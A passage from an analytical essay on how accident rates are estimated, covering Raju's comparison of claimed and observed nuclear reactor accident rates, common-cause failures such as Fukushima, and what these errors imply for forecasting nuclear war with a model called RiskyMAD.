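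Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, collected the accident rates that manufacturers or operators had given for three reactor designs planned or built in India. The rates per ten million reactor-years were 7.1 for Areva's EPR, 5.1 for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 for the Russian VVER at Kudankulam. The world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, and Raju counted eight accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel. That is about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years, roughly 700 to 5,000 times the claimed rates.

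To test the claims, Raju treated accidents as a Poisson process and started with every rate equally likely. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below some very small value λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀T)^(n + 1)/(n + 1)!.

At one accident per ten million reactor-years, the expected number of accidents in the whole record, λ₀T, is only 0.0015. Three of the eight accidents happened at Fukushima in 2011. If they count as one, n is 6 and the probability is about 4 × 10^−24.

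Raju considers it wrong to count Fukushima as one accident, because each of the three reactors contributed its own years of operation. That is right for estimating the average rate per reactor. But the Poisson calculation assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three, so it is safer to count Fukushima once, for a total of six accidents, when judging the strength of the evidence. The conclusion is the same either way, because even a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the upper limit that American regulators set as a goal for such estimates, would produce six or more accidents in this record only about 0.5% of the time.

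Raju acknowledges that 10^−24 should not be taken literally, since it depends on a simplified model. A more serious objection is that none of the accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000, neither of which had yet entered service. Safety has improved since the early years of nuclear power. *Learning Curve Estimation Techniques for Nuclear Industry*, which analyses nine accidents, puts the early accident rate at 0.04 per reactor-year, almost eighty times the average over Raju's record. A constant rate would therefore be too pessimistic for a modern reactor. Raju reports that the result holds even if safety improves exponentially, but for the AP1000 figure to be right, the AP1000 would have to be about a thousand times safer than the average reactor in the record. The record makes this hard to believe but does not rule it out. Confirming the figure directly would take about six million reactor-years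 without an accident, nearly 400 times the whole industry's experience as of 2012.

#### Failures with a common cause

The very low estimates come from multiplying the probabilities of several failures. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. That calculation is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled twelve of the thirteen backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly twelve failing in the same year would be about one in a hundred billion.

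Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, express the error as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If L is the rate of initiating events at a given moment, and D is 1 when the safety systems are down and 0 when they work, the long-run accident rate is the average of L × D, and

average of (L × D) = (average of L) × (average of D) + covariance of L and D.

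Standard assessments leave out the last term, the covariance, which makes the estimate too low when one cause both sets off the emergency and disables the protection. This often happens in the accidents that matter most, such as Fukushima. Wortman and colleagues, who work for an organization that warns of hazardous technology, argue that the omission always makes the estimate too low, because an initiating event can break a safety system but never mends one. However, the covariance is negative if an operator schedules maintenance for seasons when storms are rare, and the estimate is then too high.

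Wortman and colleagues also doubt that there is a constant rate to estimate, because earthquakes trigger others, the climate is changing, and engineers keep finding and correcting faults. In practice, a reactor will suffer at most one core-damage accident, so its "frequency" describes an imaginary reactor that melts down and restarts indefinitely. RiskyMAD's mean wait does not require the catastrophe to repeat.

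#### How regulators and the industry respond

Officials have conceded part of the criticism. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not regard the overall risk estimates in its own first big study as reliable. Regulators still went on to set numerical goals for new estimates. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, one of them from the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland, accept in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018) that the method has defects when used to state an absolute level of risk. They recommend combining it with statistics on precursors, which are incidents that went part of the way to an accident. Hellman's use of near misses follows the same reasoning.

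Raju sees the industry's position on liability as another admission. He argues that companies would worry less about paying for accidents if they believed their own figures. Westinghouse put the rate of large radioactive releases from an AP1000 at about 6 per hundred million reactor-years. At that rate, accidents costing $100 billion each would cost an average of only about $6,000 per reactor per year. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a company might want protection from a bill that would bankrupt it, however unlikely.

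### What carries over to a single world

No correction factor for RiskyMAD can be derived from the errors in these fields. Assuming a constant rate underestimated the risk for ageing disks and overestimated it for reactors that improved with experience. Ignoring common causes led to a more consistent error, usually making coincidences look too rare.

Nuclear crises probably have common causes too, since the tension that starts a crisis can also make it harder to control. Suppose the world alternates every few years between relaxed and tense periods. Relaxed periods have 0.05 crises a year, and one in six ends in catastrophe. Tense periods have 0.15 a year, and half end in catastrophe. Averaged over time, the crisis rate is 0.1 a year and the escalation probability is one third, as in RiskyMAD, but the mean wait for a catastrophe is about 25 years instead of the 30 that these averages imply.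 An analyst could avoid this error by measuring the share of all crises that escalate, since most happen in tense periods. Nobody can measure that share for nuclear war, so an estimate based on a typical year may be too low for the years in which crises happen.

Disk operators can estimate how much bad years matter because they own many products and watch each for several years. Forecasters of nuclear war have only one world to observe, so they can't make the same comparison. Operators can also replace a failed disk and improve their forecast for the next one. Reactor designers similarly learned from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Data from a first nuclear war would come too late to correct the forecast of that war.

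Forecasts of the steps that precede a catastrophe are easier to check than forecasts of the catastrophe itself. Amer and Long could test their forecasts of disk failures thoroughly, although they had no array losses to count. Forecasters could likewise publish predictions of crises, nuclear alerts and serious false alarms, and compare them with what happens. At the rate in the long list compiled by Baum and colleagues, about eight incidents would occur in a decade. That would be enough to reveal a threefold error in the incident rate but not a 30% error, and it would barely reduce the uncertainty about the chance that an incident leads to war.
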